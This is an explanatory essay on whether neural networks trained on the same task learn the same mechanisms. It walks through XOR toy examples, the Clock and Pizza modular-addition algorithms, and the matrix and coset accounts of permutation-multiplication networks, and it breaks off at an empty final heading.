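# Evidence that neural networks trained on the same task learn different solutions

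## What strong universality claims and what would count against it

A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on a large set of numbers, called its weights. Training starts from random weights and adjusts them, example by example, until the network's answers are mostly right. Two training runs that start from different random weights end with different weights, yet they often reach almost the same accuracy. The universality hypothesis is the conjecture that such networks also solve the task in the same way.

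The question belongs to mechanistic interpretability, the field that studies a network's weights and internal activity to work out how it computes its answers. The work is laborious, and it is more valuable if a mechanism found in one network also appears in others, because researchers can then learn about all of them from one careful study. Otherwise, they have to start again with every new network.

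### From convergent learning to universality

Li, Yosinski and colleagues (2015) made an early attempt to measure this in *Convergent Learning*. They trained four image classifiers of the same design on the same photographs, changing only the random initial weights. The four were almost equally accurate, between 58.65% and 58.84%. For each neuron in one network, they then looked for the neuron in another network whose activity rose and fell most closely with it. Some neurons had near-perfect counterparts, with correlations close to 1, but for others the best match reached only about 0.3. A feature is a property of the input that the network's internal activity tracks, such as a curved edge. Li and colleagues concluded that the networks shared a core of features, but that some rarer features appeared in one network and not in another.

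Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) gave the hypothesis its present form in *Zoom In*, an essay on image-recognition networks. They made three claims, all of which they called speculative: features are the basic units of neural networks, weights connect features into circuits, and analogous features and circuits form across models and tasks. For the last claim, they cited neurons that detect curves, and others that detect a boundary between coarse and fine texture, in four image networks of different designs. They called this evidence anecdotal. For better evidence, researchers would have to characterise several features, show that the same features form in many models, and then show that the same pattern of weights connects them. Correlated activity is not enough, because neurons that detect different things, such as fur and dogs' bodies, can respond to many of the same photographs. That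 objection also applies to the matching method of 2015.

Olah and colleagues thought that circuits research would change in kind, but not collapse, if universality failed. If the hypothesis held in its strongest sense, researchers could compile a "periodic table of visual features" and look up entries in each new model. If it were mostly false, they would have to concentrate on a few socially important models. *A Toy Model of Universality* (Chughtai, Chan and Nanda, 2023) adds that universality also matters for the choice of research method. Much interpretability work studies very small networks because people can take them apart completely. Its lessons carry over to large models only if small and large models share mechanisms. If they don't, researchers would do better to work on automated tools that can be applied to large models directly.

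### Strong and weak versions

Chughtai and colleagues also split the hypothesis in two. On the strong version, models with similar training all end up with the same features and circuits. On the weak version, they share only general principles, and the features and circuits each model uses to implement them are partly arbitrary. The researchers trained small networks to multiply permutations and found evidence for the weak version and against the strong one.

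A recent survey by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), *Understanding AI from the Inside*, distinguishes weak from strong universality slightly differently. It defines weak universality as convergence in algorithms or recurring computational patterns, even when models encode them differently, and strong universality as convergence of the internal representations themselves towards one canonical form. The survey finds support for the weak version in attention patterns, features and circuits that recur across models. It finds less support for the strong version, which usually rests on similarity scores that recent studies have found fragile. Two networks with the same representations but different circuits would contradict strong universality as Chughtai and colleagues define it, but it is unclear whether they would contradict the survey's version.

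The more specific wording is more useful for judging evidence. Under that wording, strong universality is the claim that networks trained on the same task learn the same specific features and circuits. Weak universality is the claim that these networks learn mechanisms from the same family, but may differ in which ones they learn. Physicists use "universality" in a sense closer to the weak version, for systems that differ in microscopic detail but share large-scale behaviour. However, *Towards Worst-Case Guarantees with Scale-Aware Interpretability* (2026) cautions that neural networks may lack the structure that produces universality in physics.

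Strong universality is easier to refute than weak universality. A single pair of networks that learn different features or circuits for the same task contradicts it. Weak universality can be defended as long as somebody can place both networks in one family, and because analysts decide how broad the family is, a loose enough version could fit any result. The claim has content only if its defenders specify which mechanisms the family includes and excludes.

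### The parts of a network

A network that handles text or arithmetic receives its input as tokens, which may be words, fragments of words or, in the small networks, numbers. It represents each token by an embedding, a vector (a list of numbers) learned in training. In a transformer, the design behind current language models, attention heads then move information between token positions. Each head computes how much weight one position should give to each of the others and moves information in those proportions.

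Layers of neurons transform the information at each position. A neuron multiplies each input by a weight, then adds up the results and a constant, called the bias, to get its pre-activation. It then applies a nonlinearity to the pre-activation. The most important nonlinearity here is ReLU, which keeps positive values and sets negative ones to zero. Without a nonlinearity, any stack of layers would reduce to a single weighted sum. At the end, the network gives every possible answer a score, called a logit, and predicts the answer with the highest logit.

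A circuit is a part of a network, such as a few attention heads and the connections between them, that carries out an identifiable computation. The seed is the number that fixes the random choices in a training run, such as the initial weights and the order of the examples. Changing only the seed leaves the task, the data and the network's design the same.

### Five ways in which equally accurate networks can differ

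**Raw weights.** A task small enough to check by hand shows why weights alone settle nothing. The input is a pair of numbers, x₁ and x₂, each 0 or 1, and the right answer is 1 when exactly one of them is 1 (logicians call this function XOR). Two neurons between input and output suffice:

- h₁ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂)
- h₂ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1)
- output = h₁ − 2h₂

For the input (1, 0), the neurons take the values 1 and 0, and the output is 1. For (1, 1), they take the values 2 and 1, and the output is 0. If we swap the neurons along with their outgoing weights, then h₁ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1), h₂ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂), and the output becomes −2h₁ + h₂. This changes four of the network's eight weights and biases, but the output is identical for every input because the sum contains the same two terms in another order.

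*Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (Zhao, Walters and Yu, 2025) catalogues ways to change a network's weights without changing the function it computes. Neurons in a layer can be reordered if they share the same nonlinearity, and ten neurons have 3,628,800 possible orders. With ReLU, a neuron's incoming weights and bias can also be tripled if its outgoing weights are divided by three. In larger networks, a change of coordinates can obscure similarities. McCann (2026), in *Polymorphism Is Rotation*, applied a feature-extraction tool fitted to one small language model to models trained from other seeds. The tool reconstructed their internal activity worse than a constant guess would have, but after a single rotation of the coordinates it worked almost as well as a tool fitted to the other model. A difference in raw weights is therefore not evidence against strong universality until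 someone has ruled out explanations of this kind.

**Location.** The same computation can occur in different places in two networks. Moving an attention head within a layer only reorders the heads, but moving it to a later layer is a real change because that layer receives input that more steps have already processed. In *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability*, Bali, Stanley and colleagues (2026) trained language models of the same design from many seeds and compared their heads by the attention patterns they produced on the same prompts. Most heads found their best match in the same layer of the other model, but in the middle layers a good share of the matches were in neighbouring layers. This counts against strong universality only if a circuit's location is part of its definition. Olah and colleagues define a circuit by its features and the weights between them, so a circuit can move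 between layers and still count as the same one. Even so, an analyst can't rely on a known head's layer number to find it in another model.

**Features.** Finding a feature that one network uses and another lacks would count against strong universality, but it is hard to show that a feature is missing. Li and colleagues pointed out that one network might spread its sensitivity to faces over six neurons and another over five, so that one of the six seems to have no partner although both networks capture the same information. Internal activity can also differ without affecting the output. Adding a third neuron with an outgoing weight of 0 to the XOR network changes its activity but not its answers. Theiss, Saxe and colleagues (2026) showed in *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks* that networks that compute exactly the same function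 can have nearly uncorrelated patterns of internal similarity between inputs. Researchers therefore have to compare the features that networks use, which they can identify only by altering a feature and checking whether the output changes.

**Algorithm.** Two networks can also go through different steps. XOR has another solution with two neurons:

- h₁ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂)
- h₂ = ReLU(x₂ − x₁)
- output = h₁ + h₂

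The earlier network counts the ones and makes a correction when the count reaches two, while this one measures how far apart the inputs are. No swap or rescaling turns one into the other. This kind of difference is the most damaging to universality because it also threatens the weak version if no reasonable family covers both algorithms. The best-known candidate for such a difference is between Clock and Pizza, two algorithms for addition on a circle, although *On the geometry and topology of representations* (2025) disputes that they are separate.

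**Behaviour on unfamiliar inputs.** The XOR networks agree on all four inputs that the task contains, and they part company elsewhere.

| Input | Counting network | Counting network, neurons swapped | Distance network |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| (0, 1) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| (1, 0) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| (1, 1) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| (½, ½) | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Training produces such splits without anyone designing them. Theiss and colleagues trained two-neuron ReLU networks on XOR from random starting points and obtained six distinct solutions, in two families that compute different functions. In larger networks, researchers look for the same effect by testing on examples from a different source than the training examples, which is called an out-of-distribution test.

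Differences in behaviour are the easiest to detect, because finding them doesn't require examining the network's internals. Matching behaviour is much weaker evidence about how networks work inside. In *Same behavior, different mechanism*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) built a network whose units feed back into one another and a one-way chain of units that respond to inputs with exactly the same probabilities after a given delay. Trials that only set the input and read the output at that delay cannot tell the two apart, however many are run. With a recording from a single internal unit, about 17 trials are enough to distinguish them at odds of 20 to 1.

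### Three questions to ask of every case

Differences between networks count most against strong universality when only the random seed varied. If the designs differed as well, defenders can answer that the claim covers only networks trained in similar ways. Training settings also affect how much two networks agree, even when the task is the same. Bali and colleagues found that attention heads became considerably more alike across seeds when they switched to a training method with a different form of weight decay, which keeps shrinking the weights during training.

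Calling two networks "different" means little unless the level of comparison is specified, because the same pair can pass one test of sameness and fail another. In *From Plato to Aristotle*, Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) examined four studies that disagreed about whether large models converge, and traced the disagreement to the fact that some used stricter criteria than others. A lenient criterion requires each input to have the same nearest neighbours inside both models. A stricter one compares all the distances between inputs. If one model stretches the other's distances unevenly but keeps their order, the pair satisfies the lenient criterion but can still fail the strict one.

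Apparent differences between networks may come from how analysts describe them. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) repeatedly ran an automatic circuit-finding method on five language models that had to copy a sequence, varying how common the tokens in the sequence were. They obtained 75 circuits, and those from the same model looked different even when the researchers repeated a run under the same conditions. Yet in every model except the smallest, the connections that most of its circuits shared recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. The method can detect real differences, as it did in small transformers that the researchers had trained to follow two separate rules. Anyone comparing circuits from two networks should therefore first measure how much circuits from a single network differ.

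Cut-offs can also create differences. He and colleagues trained 30 small networks to track whether the number of ones in a sequence so far is odd or even. All 30 reached 100% accuracy. The smallest set of units that carried the answer had two members in ten networks, three in nineteen and four in one. But a set qualified only if transplanting its activity from another input made the output follow that input more than 90% of the time. Two networks whose best pairs of units succeed 89% and 91% of the time would therefore get different counts. In ten of the 30 networks, the count changed during training while accuracy did not.

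## Adding numbers on a circle: the Clock and Pizza algorithms

Modular addition wraps around to zero at a fixed number, called the modulus. On a twelve-hour clock, three hours after 10 is 1, so 10 + 3 = 1 modulo 12. With a modulus p, there are p² pairs of numbers to add. Researchers train a network on some of these pairs and test it on the rest. The network receives each number as a separate token, so nothing in the input shows that 10 comes after 9.

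### Clock

*Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (Nanda, Lieberum and colleagues, 2023) explains how a one-layer transformer had learned to add modulo 113. The network's embeddings placed the numbers on circles, and the network added them by adding their angles, an algorithm now known as Clock.

On each circle, the number a sits at the angle w·a, where w = 360° × k/p. The whole number k is the frequency. With p = 12 and k = 1, consecutive numbers lie 30° apart, as on a dial. With k = 5 they lie 150° apart. For 10 + 3 at frequency 1, the steps are:

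1. **Embed.** The number 10 goes to 300°, at coordinates (0.5, −0.87), and 3 goes to 90°, at (0, 1).
2. **Add the angles.** The network computes cos(w(a+b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb), and sin(w(a+b)) = sin(wa)cos(wb) + cos(wa)sin(wb). The result is (0.87, 0.5), which is the point at 390°, or 30°.
3. **Score each candidate c.** The logit is highest for the number at that angle.

Clock logit = cos(w(a + b − c))

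The correct answer, 1, gets a logit of 1, and its neighbours 0 and 2 each get 0.87.

The second step multiplies a coordinate of one input by a coordinate of the other. Attention can do this because the weight it gives to each position depends on the tokens, but a layer of neurons can't do it easily because it multiplies its inputs only by fixed weights.

### Pizza

Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, removed that option. They held the attention weights constant, so that both positions always counted equally, and the network still learned to add perfectly. They concluded that it used a different algorithm, which they called Pizza. It starts from the same circles:

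1. **Embed.** As before, 10 goes to 300° and 3 to 90°.
2. **Average the two points.** The midpoint is (0.25, 0.07), which lies 0.26 from the centre in the direction 15°.
3. **Double the direction and keep the length.** This gives a point at 30°, still 0.26 from the centre.
4. **Score each candidate c** against that point.

Pizza logit = |cos(w(a − b)/2)| × cos(w(a + b − c))

The doubling works because all pairs with the same sum have midpoints on one line through the centre. For example, midpoints at 15° and 195° both correspond to the answer 1, because doubling either angle gives 30°. The disc therefore divides into pairs of opposite slices, one pair for each answer, which is why the algorithm is called Pizza.

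A network can double an angle using only absolute values, and two ReLU neurons can compute an absolute value, since |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x). The network can then use the approximation |cos t| − |sin t| ≈ cos 2t. This is rough. At t = 15°, the left side is 0.71 and the right side is 0.87. Trained networks are more accurate because they combine more neurons. One network that Zhong and colleagues analyzed used 44 neurons for a single circle.

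The two formulas differ only in the first factor of the Pizza logit, the distance of the midpoint from the centre. For 10 + 3, the correct logit is 1 under Clock but 0.26 under Pizza. For 0 + 1, whose points are neighbours, it is 0.97 under Pizza. Zhong and colleagues proved that this factor appears in any weighted sum of the four coordinates that treats the two inputs alike.

The factor is also a weakness of Pizza when the two numbers lie opposite each other on the dial, because their midpoint is then the centre. For both 1 + 7 and 2 + 8, Pizza therefore gives every candidate a logit of 0, even though the sums are 8 and 10.

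An odd modulus has no exactly opposite points, but some pairs come close. With p = 59 and k = 1, two numbers that are 29 apart have a midpoint 0.03 from the centre. On a circle with k = 2, the same numbers are neighbours and their midpoint is 0.999 from the centre. A network that adds the logits from several circles can therefore handle pairs that are nearly opposite on one of them. When Zhong and colleagues kept only one circle in their Pizza network, its accuracy fell to 32.8%. Accuracy was 91.4% with three circles and 100% with all six.

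### Telling the two apart

Zhong and colleagues trained their networks on addition modulo 59, using 80% of the 3,481 possible pairs. Model A had constant attention, and Model B had ordinary trainable attention. They compared the two models using measures derived from the formulas.

*Gradient symmetricity* measures how similarly small changes to the first and second embeddings affect a logit. Pizza starts by averaging the embeddings, so the two effects match and the score is close to 100%. Under Clock, the effect of changing one embedding depends on the other embedding, so the two effects generally differ.

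*Distance irrelevance* uses only the logits of correct answers. It divides their typical spread among input pairs with the same difference a − b by their spread over all pairs. A value near 0 means the difference largely determines the logit, as in the Pizza formula, and a value near 1 means the logit barely depends on the difference.

| | Model A (constant attention) | Model B (trainable attention) |
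|---|---|---|
| Gradient symmetricity | 99.37% | 33.36% |
| Distance irrelevance | 0.17 | 0.85 |
| Accuracy with three circles | 91.4% | 100% |
| Algorithm | Pizza | Clock |

The first sentence of the paper's section 4 swaps the names, but the measurements make clear that this is a mistake.

Distance irrelevance is harder to interpret for Clock than for Pizza. If a network followed the Clock formula exactly, every correct logit would be 1 and there would be no spread to measure. Model B's 0.85 therefore reflects variation that the formula doesn't explain, which Zhong and colleagues found to depend on the sum a + b. They also gave two different boundaries, 0.4 when describing typical values and 0.6 when sorting their runs.

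Zhong and colleagues also fitted both formulas to Model A's logits, one circle at a time. The Pizza formula explained about 99% of the variance and the Clock formula about 75%. Each formula fits the other's output well, so the 75% isn't partial support for Clock. In *Grokking Can Be Steered*, Sager, Vilimelis Aceituno and colleagues (2026) generated artificial logits from each formula and found that either one explains 81% of the variance of the other. This follows from the algebra, because the square of the average of |cos|, divided by the average of cos², is 8/π², or 0.81. A high score for one formula therefore isn't enough to distinguish Clock from Pizza. Zhong and colleagues' result is informative because they fitted both formulas to the same network and the Pizza formula left almost nothing unexplained.

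### What differed between the networks

Model A and Model B differ in design, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of the seed. To find out what determines which algorithm a network learns, Zhong and colleagues introduced an *attention rate*, which blends constant attention (0) with trainable attention (1). They trained many one-layer networks at random rates, and in a second experiment they also varied the width (the length of the embedding vectors). Low rates mostly gave Pizza and high rates mostly gave Clock, with a sharp transition between them. In wider networks, the transition came at a higher rate. Zhong and colleagues explain this by proposing that extra width benefits the layers of neurons more than it benefits attention.

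The boundary is not absolute, because Zhong and colleagues obtained a Pizza network with a width of 1024 and fully trainable attention "after several tries". This comes closer to showing a difference between seeds, but they did not report whether the other tries produced Clock or something else. They also saw a Pizza-like pattern appear early in training and later fade in a network with trainable attention, and they suggested that some networks run Clock on some circles and Pizza on others.

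Most of the networks that Zhong and colleagues trained fit neither the Clock nor the Pizza category. Among the one-layer networks that reached 100% accuracy on the held-out pairs, only 34.31% had circular embeddings. For networks with two, three and four layers, the shares were 9.95%, 11.55% and 6.08%. The other networks' embeddings formed lines or looping curves in three dimensions, and Zhong and colleagues left the study of their algorithms to later work.

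These non-circular solutions could be stronger evidence against universality than Clock and Pizza are, but the test for circularity was strict. It required the four strongest directions in the embeddings to match pure waves almost perfectly. Principal component analysis, the standard method for finding those directions, can mix two equally strong circles together, so a network with two such circles could fail the test. Some of the networks classified as non-circular may therefore use circles.

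### One scheme for both

In *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) argued that Clock and Pizza both carry out the same, more general procedure. They start from the Chinese Remainder Theorem, a result about recovering a number from its remainders. For example, 10 + 3 leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 3, so the answer on a 12-hour dial must be 1, 4, 7 or 10. It also leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 4, so the answer must be 1, 5 or 9. The answer is therefore 1, the only number on both lists.

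In group theory, each list is called a coset. A prime modulus such as 59 has no useful lists of this kind, so McCracken and colleagues replaced them with *approximate cosets*, sets of numbers that lie close together on one of the network's circles. Model A's three main circles have frequencies 17, 3 and 44. If the correct answer is 10, its nearest neighbours are 3 and 17 on the first circle, 30 and 49 on the second, and 6 and 14 on the third. Each circle gives high scores to 10 and a group of nearby candidates, but the groups differ, so only 10 scores highly on all three. In a real network, the groups are broad, with scores that fall off gradually towards the edges, and the network adds these scores instead of comparing lists.

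McCracken and colleagues proved that the number of frequencies a network needs grows only with the logarithm of the modulus. For p = 59, their formula implies that five randomly chosen frequencies have at least a 90% chance of making the correct logit exceed every other by more than a tenth of its own value. For a modulus a hundred times larger, nine are enough. The number of frequencies in trained Clock networks, Pizza networks and networks without attention closely followed a logarithmic curve. The proof assumes logits without Pizza's distance factor, so for Pizza networks the evidence of logarithmic growth is the measured counts.

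They also found that nearly every first-layer neuron's pre-activation is close to a *simple neuron*, the sum of one wave in a and one wave in b at the same frequency. This held across designs, seeds and training settings. Many neurons in the later layers of transformers also needed *second-order* terms, which are waves in the sum a + b and so require multiplication, but networks without attention did not need them.

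The scheme excludes some networks, such as one that memorised its answers or one whose neurons did not follow waves. But it describes a family of mechanisms, and so supports weak universality. McCracken and colleagues compared it to a search algorithm that two programmers implement with different data structures, and they accepted that very different Clock and Pizza circuits could compute the features. They could not explain why networks with one hidden layer and no trainable embedding learned all the available frequencies, which number about half the modulus, while those with trainable embeddings or extra layers learned only a few.

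### Discs and doughnuts

*On the geometry and topology of representations*, a later paper by several of the same researchers, goes further and argues that networks with constant and with trainable attention use the same algorithm and equivalent internal shapes. It starts from the simple neuron, whose pre-activation is

cos(wa + φ) + cos(wb + ψ)

where φ and ψ are phases, the amounts by which the neuron shifts each wave. If φ = ψ, this equals

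(cos wa + cos wb) cos φ − (sin wa + sin wb) sin φ.

All neurons of one frequency then depend on just two quantities, the sums in brackets. These sums are twice the coordinates of Pizza's midpoint, so the pre-activations for all pairs of inputs fill a flat disc. If φ and ψ instead vary independently between neurons, the pre-activations depend on all four coordinates of the two embeddings and form a torus, the surface of a doughnut.

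The researchers found the disc in both a Clock network and a Pizza network that Zhong and colleagues had published. In each, two directions accounted for more than 99% of the variation in the pre-activations at one frequency. A network that concatenated its two embeddings (placed them end to end instead of adding them) showed the torus, with four directions each accounting for about 25% of the variation.

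They then trained many networks of four designs and recorded which pair of inputs activated each neuron most. If a neuron's phases for the two inputs are equal, that pair lies on the diagonal a = b. They compared the distributions of these pairs using a statistical distance that is 0 when distributions are identical. The two attention settings were 0.02 to 0.03 apart, while each was 0.17 to 0.21 from the concatenating design. It is unclear how many networks they trained, because the main text describes 703 across the four designs, but two appendices give 703 of each, which would total 2,812.

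This is good evidence that trainable attention seldom produces the pure Clock algorithm, in which the sum of the angles is computed before the first layer of neurons, but it doesn't show that the two kinds of network compute in the same way. The paper applies Zhong and colleagues' measures in an appendix. The two settings are 0.78 apart on gradient symmetricity, a gap labelled very strong in its table, but only 0.21 apart on distance irrelevance. Neither measure separates every pair of networks, but gradient symmetricity is the one Zhong and colleagues used to rule out Clock.

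Another appendix suggests a likely reason. Some first-layer neurons in the trainable-attention networks combine a simple neuron with a second-order term at the same frequency. Trainable attention supplies the multiplication this term needs, although too weakly for every neuron to depend on it, and constant attention can't supply it at all. The two groups were also trained with different learning rates and weight decay, so attention may not be the only cause of the remaining differences.

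The paper treats the disc and the torus as one family because a disc is a flattened torus. That family is very broad. In a network with constant attention or none, each first-layer pre-activation is a weighted sum of the two embeddings plus a constant, so if the embeddings lie on circles, the pre-activations must form a torus or a flattened version of one, whatever the later layers do. Only the networks with trainable attention, which have second-order terms, could have fallen outside the family. The difference between the two shapes also matters for the task, because opposite pairs meet at the centre of a disc but stay apart on a torus.

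Clock and Pizza are therefore better described as two ends of a range than as separate algorithms. Networks with trainable attention share most of their first-layer geometry with Pizza and add a varying amount of Clock's multiplication. Zhong and colleagues' mixed networks fit this description too.

### What the random seed changes

Sager and colleagues kept the network design fixed and varied the learning rule, which is the method for turning errors into weight changes. They trained networks without attention to add modulo 31. In their main comparison, distance irrelevance was between 0.976 and 0.990 for every seed of every rule, so no run came near Pizza. This is limited support for universality, because the networks concatenated the inputs, and Zhong and colleagues had already found very high values with that design. The networks also still differed from each other. With the same data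 and learning rule, the logits of networks that started from different weights had a correlation of only about 0.45.

One thing that initial weights can change is the choice of frequencies. He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, analysed how a neuron in a two-layer network comes to use a single frequency. Its random initial weights are a mixture of waves at every frequency. Each wave has a strength α in the neuron's incoming weights, a strength β in its outgoing weights, and a mismatch D between the phases of the two. For small initial weights and a squaring nonlinearity, which is easier to analyse than ReLU, the strengths at first grow at approximately these rates:

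- growth of α ≈ 2p × α × β × cos D
- growth of β ≈ p × α² × cos D

Meanwhile, D shrinks towards zero. Strong, well-aligned waves grow fastest, and their growth speeds up as they get larger. If two waves are in phase and one starts 10% stronger, then in the equations the weaker one has grown only about tenfold when the stronger one reaches infinity. The real network leaves this early stage well before then, but one frequency already dominates the neuron when it does. He, Wang and colleagues call this a lottery, in which the initial weights are the tickets.

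The theory has limits. Memana (2026), in *A Counterexample to Fourier Alignment in Single-Neuron Modular Addition*, proved that a ReLU neuron trained on its own can, with positive probability, switch off permanently while its weights are still spread evenly over all frequencies, although a single neuron could never learn the whole task. The lottery also takes place in each neuron separately. The networks that He, Wang and colleagues studied had 512 neurons and only 11 possible frequencies, so every frequency won in at least one neuron and the network had the full set. In a network that keeps only a few frequencies, the same competition would give different seeds different sets.

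Whether such networks have different features depends on how finely one describes them. Multiplying every number by 7 modulo 59 turns a circle of frequency 17 into one of frequency 1 and keeps all the sums correct, so no single frequency is special. But the network receives the original numbers, so a researcher who finds frequency 17 in one network may not find it in another.

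## Multiplying permutations: competing explanations of the same kind of network

Unlike addition, multiplying permutations usually gives a different result when the order changes. Chughtai and colleagues trained small networks on this harder task and concluded that the networks multiply matrices. Stander, Yu and colleagues used the same setup in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets* (2024) and concluded that the networks sort permutations into cosets and check whether the cosets match. The two teams' dispute is about how to interpret the same kind of network, so it isn't evidence that networks learn different solutions. That evidence comes from comparing networks trained with different random seeds.

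### Permutations, cosets and representations

A permutation rearranges a fixed set of elements. The product of two permutations is the result of carrying out one after the other, starting with the one on the right. Let s be the permutation of 1, 2 and 3 that swaps 1 and 2, and let t be the one that swaps 2 and 3. The product st sends 1 to 2, 2 to 3 and 3 to 1, while ts sends 1 to 3, 3 to 2 and 2 to 1. The permutations of three elements form a group called S3, which has 6 members. S5 has 120 members and S6 has 720.

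A subgroup is a smaller group inside a group, so the product of any two of its members is also a member. In S3, the permutations that leave 3 in place form a subgroup H, which consists of s and the identity (the permutation that moves nothing). Multiplying both members of H by t gives a coset, and the side matters:

- tH contains t and ts, the two permutations that send 3 to 2.
- Ht contains t and st, the two permutations that send 2 to 3.

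Each coset of the first form contains all the permutations that send 3 to a particular place, and each coset of the second form contains all those that send a particular element to 3. Another subgroup contains the even permutations, which can be made with an even number of swaps. Its two cosets are the even permutations and the odd ones.

A representation assigns a matrix to each permutation so that multiplying two matrices gives the matrix of the permutations' product. The sign representation uses 1×1 matrices, with 1 for even permutations and −1 for odd ones. S3 also has a representation by 2×2 matrices. If 1, 2 and 3 are the corners of an equilateral triangle centred on the origin, every permutation is a rotation or reflection of the triangle. This representation is irreducible, meaning it doesn't split into smaller ones. The same construction for S5 uses five evenly spaced points in four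 dimensions and gives the *standard* representation, with 4×4 matrices. S5 has seven irreducible representations, but one of them assigns 1 to every permutation, so it is useless for the task.

### The matrix account

The networks embed the left and right permutations separately and pass both embeddings to one layer of ReLU neurons. For S5 there are 128 neurons, 120 possible answers and 14,400 pairs of inputs, of which the network trains on 40%. Chughtai and colleagues proposed that it multiplies permutations a and b in three steps:

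1. **Embed.** The network turns a and b into the matrices ρ(a) and ρ(b) of some representation ρ.
2. **Multiply.** The neurons compute ρ(a)ρ(b), which equals ρ(ab).
3. **Score each candidate c.** The logit is the trace, or sum of the diagonal entries, of ρ(ab) multiplied by the inverse of ρ(c).

If c is the right answer, the last product is the identity matrix, which has the largest possible trace. With the triangle representation of S3, the right answer scores 2, three wrong answers score 0 and the other two score −1. The sign representation isn't enough on its own to identify the answer, because it gives half of the candidates the top score. In modular addition, the matrices are rotations, each frequency is a separate representation, and the trace is twice the Clock logit.

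Chughtai and colleagues examined one S5 network in detail. Traces from the sign and standard representations explained 84.8% of the variance in its logits, and the same two representations accounted for almost all the variation in its embeddings. Seven neurons tracked the sign representation, 119 tracked the standard one, and two never fired. A change of coordinates recovered the standard matrix of ab almost exactly from the neurons' activity. Removing the part of the activity that corresponds to this matrix raised the loss (the measure of error that training reduces) from about 0.000002 to 7.55, which is higher than the 4.79 produced by giving every answer the same logit.

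This is strong evidence that the neurons carry the information in the product matrix, but weaker evidence that they get it by multiplying matrices, because Chughtai and colleagues spelled out only how ReLU neurons multiply 1×1 matrices.

### The coset account

Because there is no nonlinearity between the embeddings and the neurons, each neuron's pre-activation is the sum of a number that depends on the left permutation and a number that depends on the right one. Stander and colleagues looked at how these numbers vary across permutations.

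The simplest case is the sign neuron. Its left number is 1 for even permutations and −1 for odd ones, and its right number has the opposite signs.

| Left | Right | Pre-activation | After ReLU | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| even | even | 1 − 1 = 0 | 0 | even |
| odd | odd | −1 + 1 = 0 | 0 | even |
| even | odd | 1 + 1 = 2 | 2 | odd |
| odd | even | −1 − 1 = −2 | 0 | odd |

The neuron fires only when the left permutation is even and the right one is odd. (The paper's list of cases swaps the last two rows, but its formula and diagram agree with this table.) A second neuron with the signs reversed fires in the other case where the product is odd, when the left permutation is odd and the right one is even.

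Other neurons test where the product sends a particular element, and one of them tests whether the product sends 5 to 1. The right permutation acts first and sends 5 to some element. The product sends 5 to 1 only if the left permutation then sends that element to 1. The neuron's left number depends on which element the left permutation sends to 1, and its right number depends on where the right permutation sends 5.

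| Element | Left number, if the left permutation sends this element to 1 | Right number, if the right permutation sends 5 to this element |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | −4 |
| 2 | 2 | −2 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | −2 | 2 |
| 5 | −4 | 4 |

Suppose the right permutation sends 5 to 2 and the left one sends 2 to 1. The numbers are −2 and 2, which cancel, and the product sends 5 to 1. If the right permutation sends 5 to 4 instead, the numbers are 2 and 2, so the neuron fires with a value of 4. The product then sends 5 somewhere other than 1. The paper describes the products for which the neuron doesn't fire as those that send 1 to 5, but with right-to-left multiplication, its formulas give those that send 5 to 1.

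A neuron can output 0 even when there is no match. If the right permutation sends 5 to 2 and the left one sends 4 to 1, the sum is −4, which ReLU turns into 0. The network therefore needs another neuron with reversed signs here too. When either neuron fires, it lowers the logits of all candidates that send 5 to 1. There are 25 such tests, one for each pair of elements, and together they identify every permutation in S5.

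The same construction works for other subgroups, so Stander and colleagues searched all 156 subgroups of S5 and all 1,455 of S6. For each neuron and subgroup, they added up the variance of the neuron's numbers within each coset and divided by the total variance. A score near 0 means the numbers depend only on the coset. In 128 networks trained on S5 and 100 trained on S6, more than 99.2% of neurons scored below 1 for some subgroup. In the median S5 network, 104 of the 128 neurons scored below 0.00001.

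Deleting the neurons that scored 1 or more left accuracy unchanged in 126 of the 128 S5 networks, and accuracy fell to 99% and 98% in the other two. The median network still got every answer right after losing the 24 neurons that scored 0.00001 or more. The neurons that follow cosets are therefore enough for the task in most networks.

### Interventions that fit more than one account

Stander and colleagues also tested three predictions of the coset account by altering the S5 networks, and all three held. According to the account, swapping the left and right embeddings would ruin the answers, and so would reversing the sign of only one of them, because matching numbers would no longer cancel. Replacing ReLU with the absolute value would help, because each neuron would then detect mismatches in both directions.

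However, in *Towards a Unified and Verified Understanding of Group-Operation Networks*, Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) made the same changes to networks that add modulo 53 and got the same pattern. Exact cosets can't explain this result because 53 is prime, although the approximate cosets of McCracken and colleagues could still contribute.

| Change | S5: accuracy | S5: loss | Addition modulo 53: accuracy | Addition modulo 53: loss |
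|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.99% | 1.97 × 10⁻⁶ | 99.55% | 0.0711 |
| Swap the embeddings | 1% | 4.76 | 3.85% | 4.15 |
| Reverse both signs | 100% | 1.97 × 10⁻⁶ | 99.69% | 0.0663 |
| Reverse the left sign | 0% | 22.39 | 0% | 17.2 |
| Reverse the right sign | 0% | 22.36 | 0% | 17.2 |
| Absolute value for ReLU | 100% | 3.69 × 10⁻¹³ | 99.88% | 0.0045 |

Loss fell when the absolute value replaced ReLU, which had seemed the most distinctive result because the matrix account doesn't predict it. Wu and colleagues offer a more general explanation. ReLU(x) equals x/2 + |x|/2, and in the circuit they propose, the x/2 terms cancel when summed across neurons. Using the absolute value instead therefore doubles the logits, which lowers the loss by making a network that is already right more confident. The interventions could have refuted the coset account, but their results give little reason to prefer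 it to its rivals.

### Why the evidence for matrices also fits cosets

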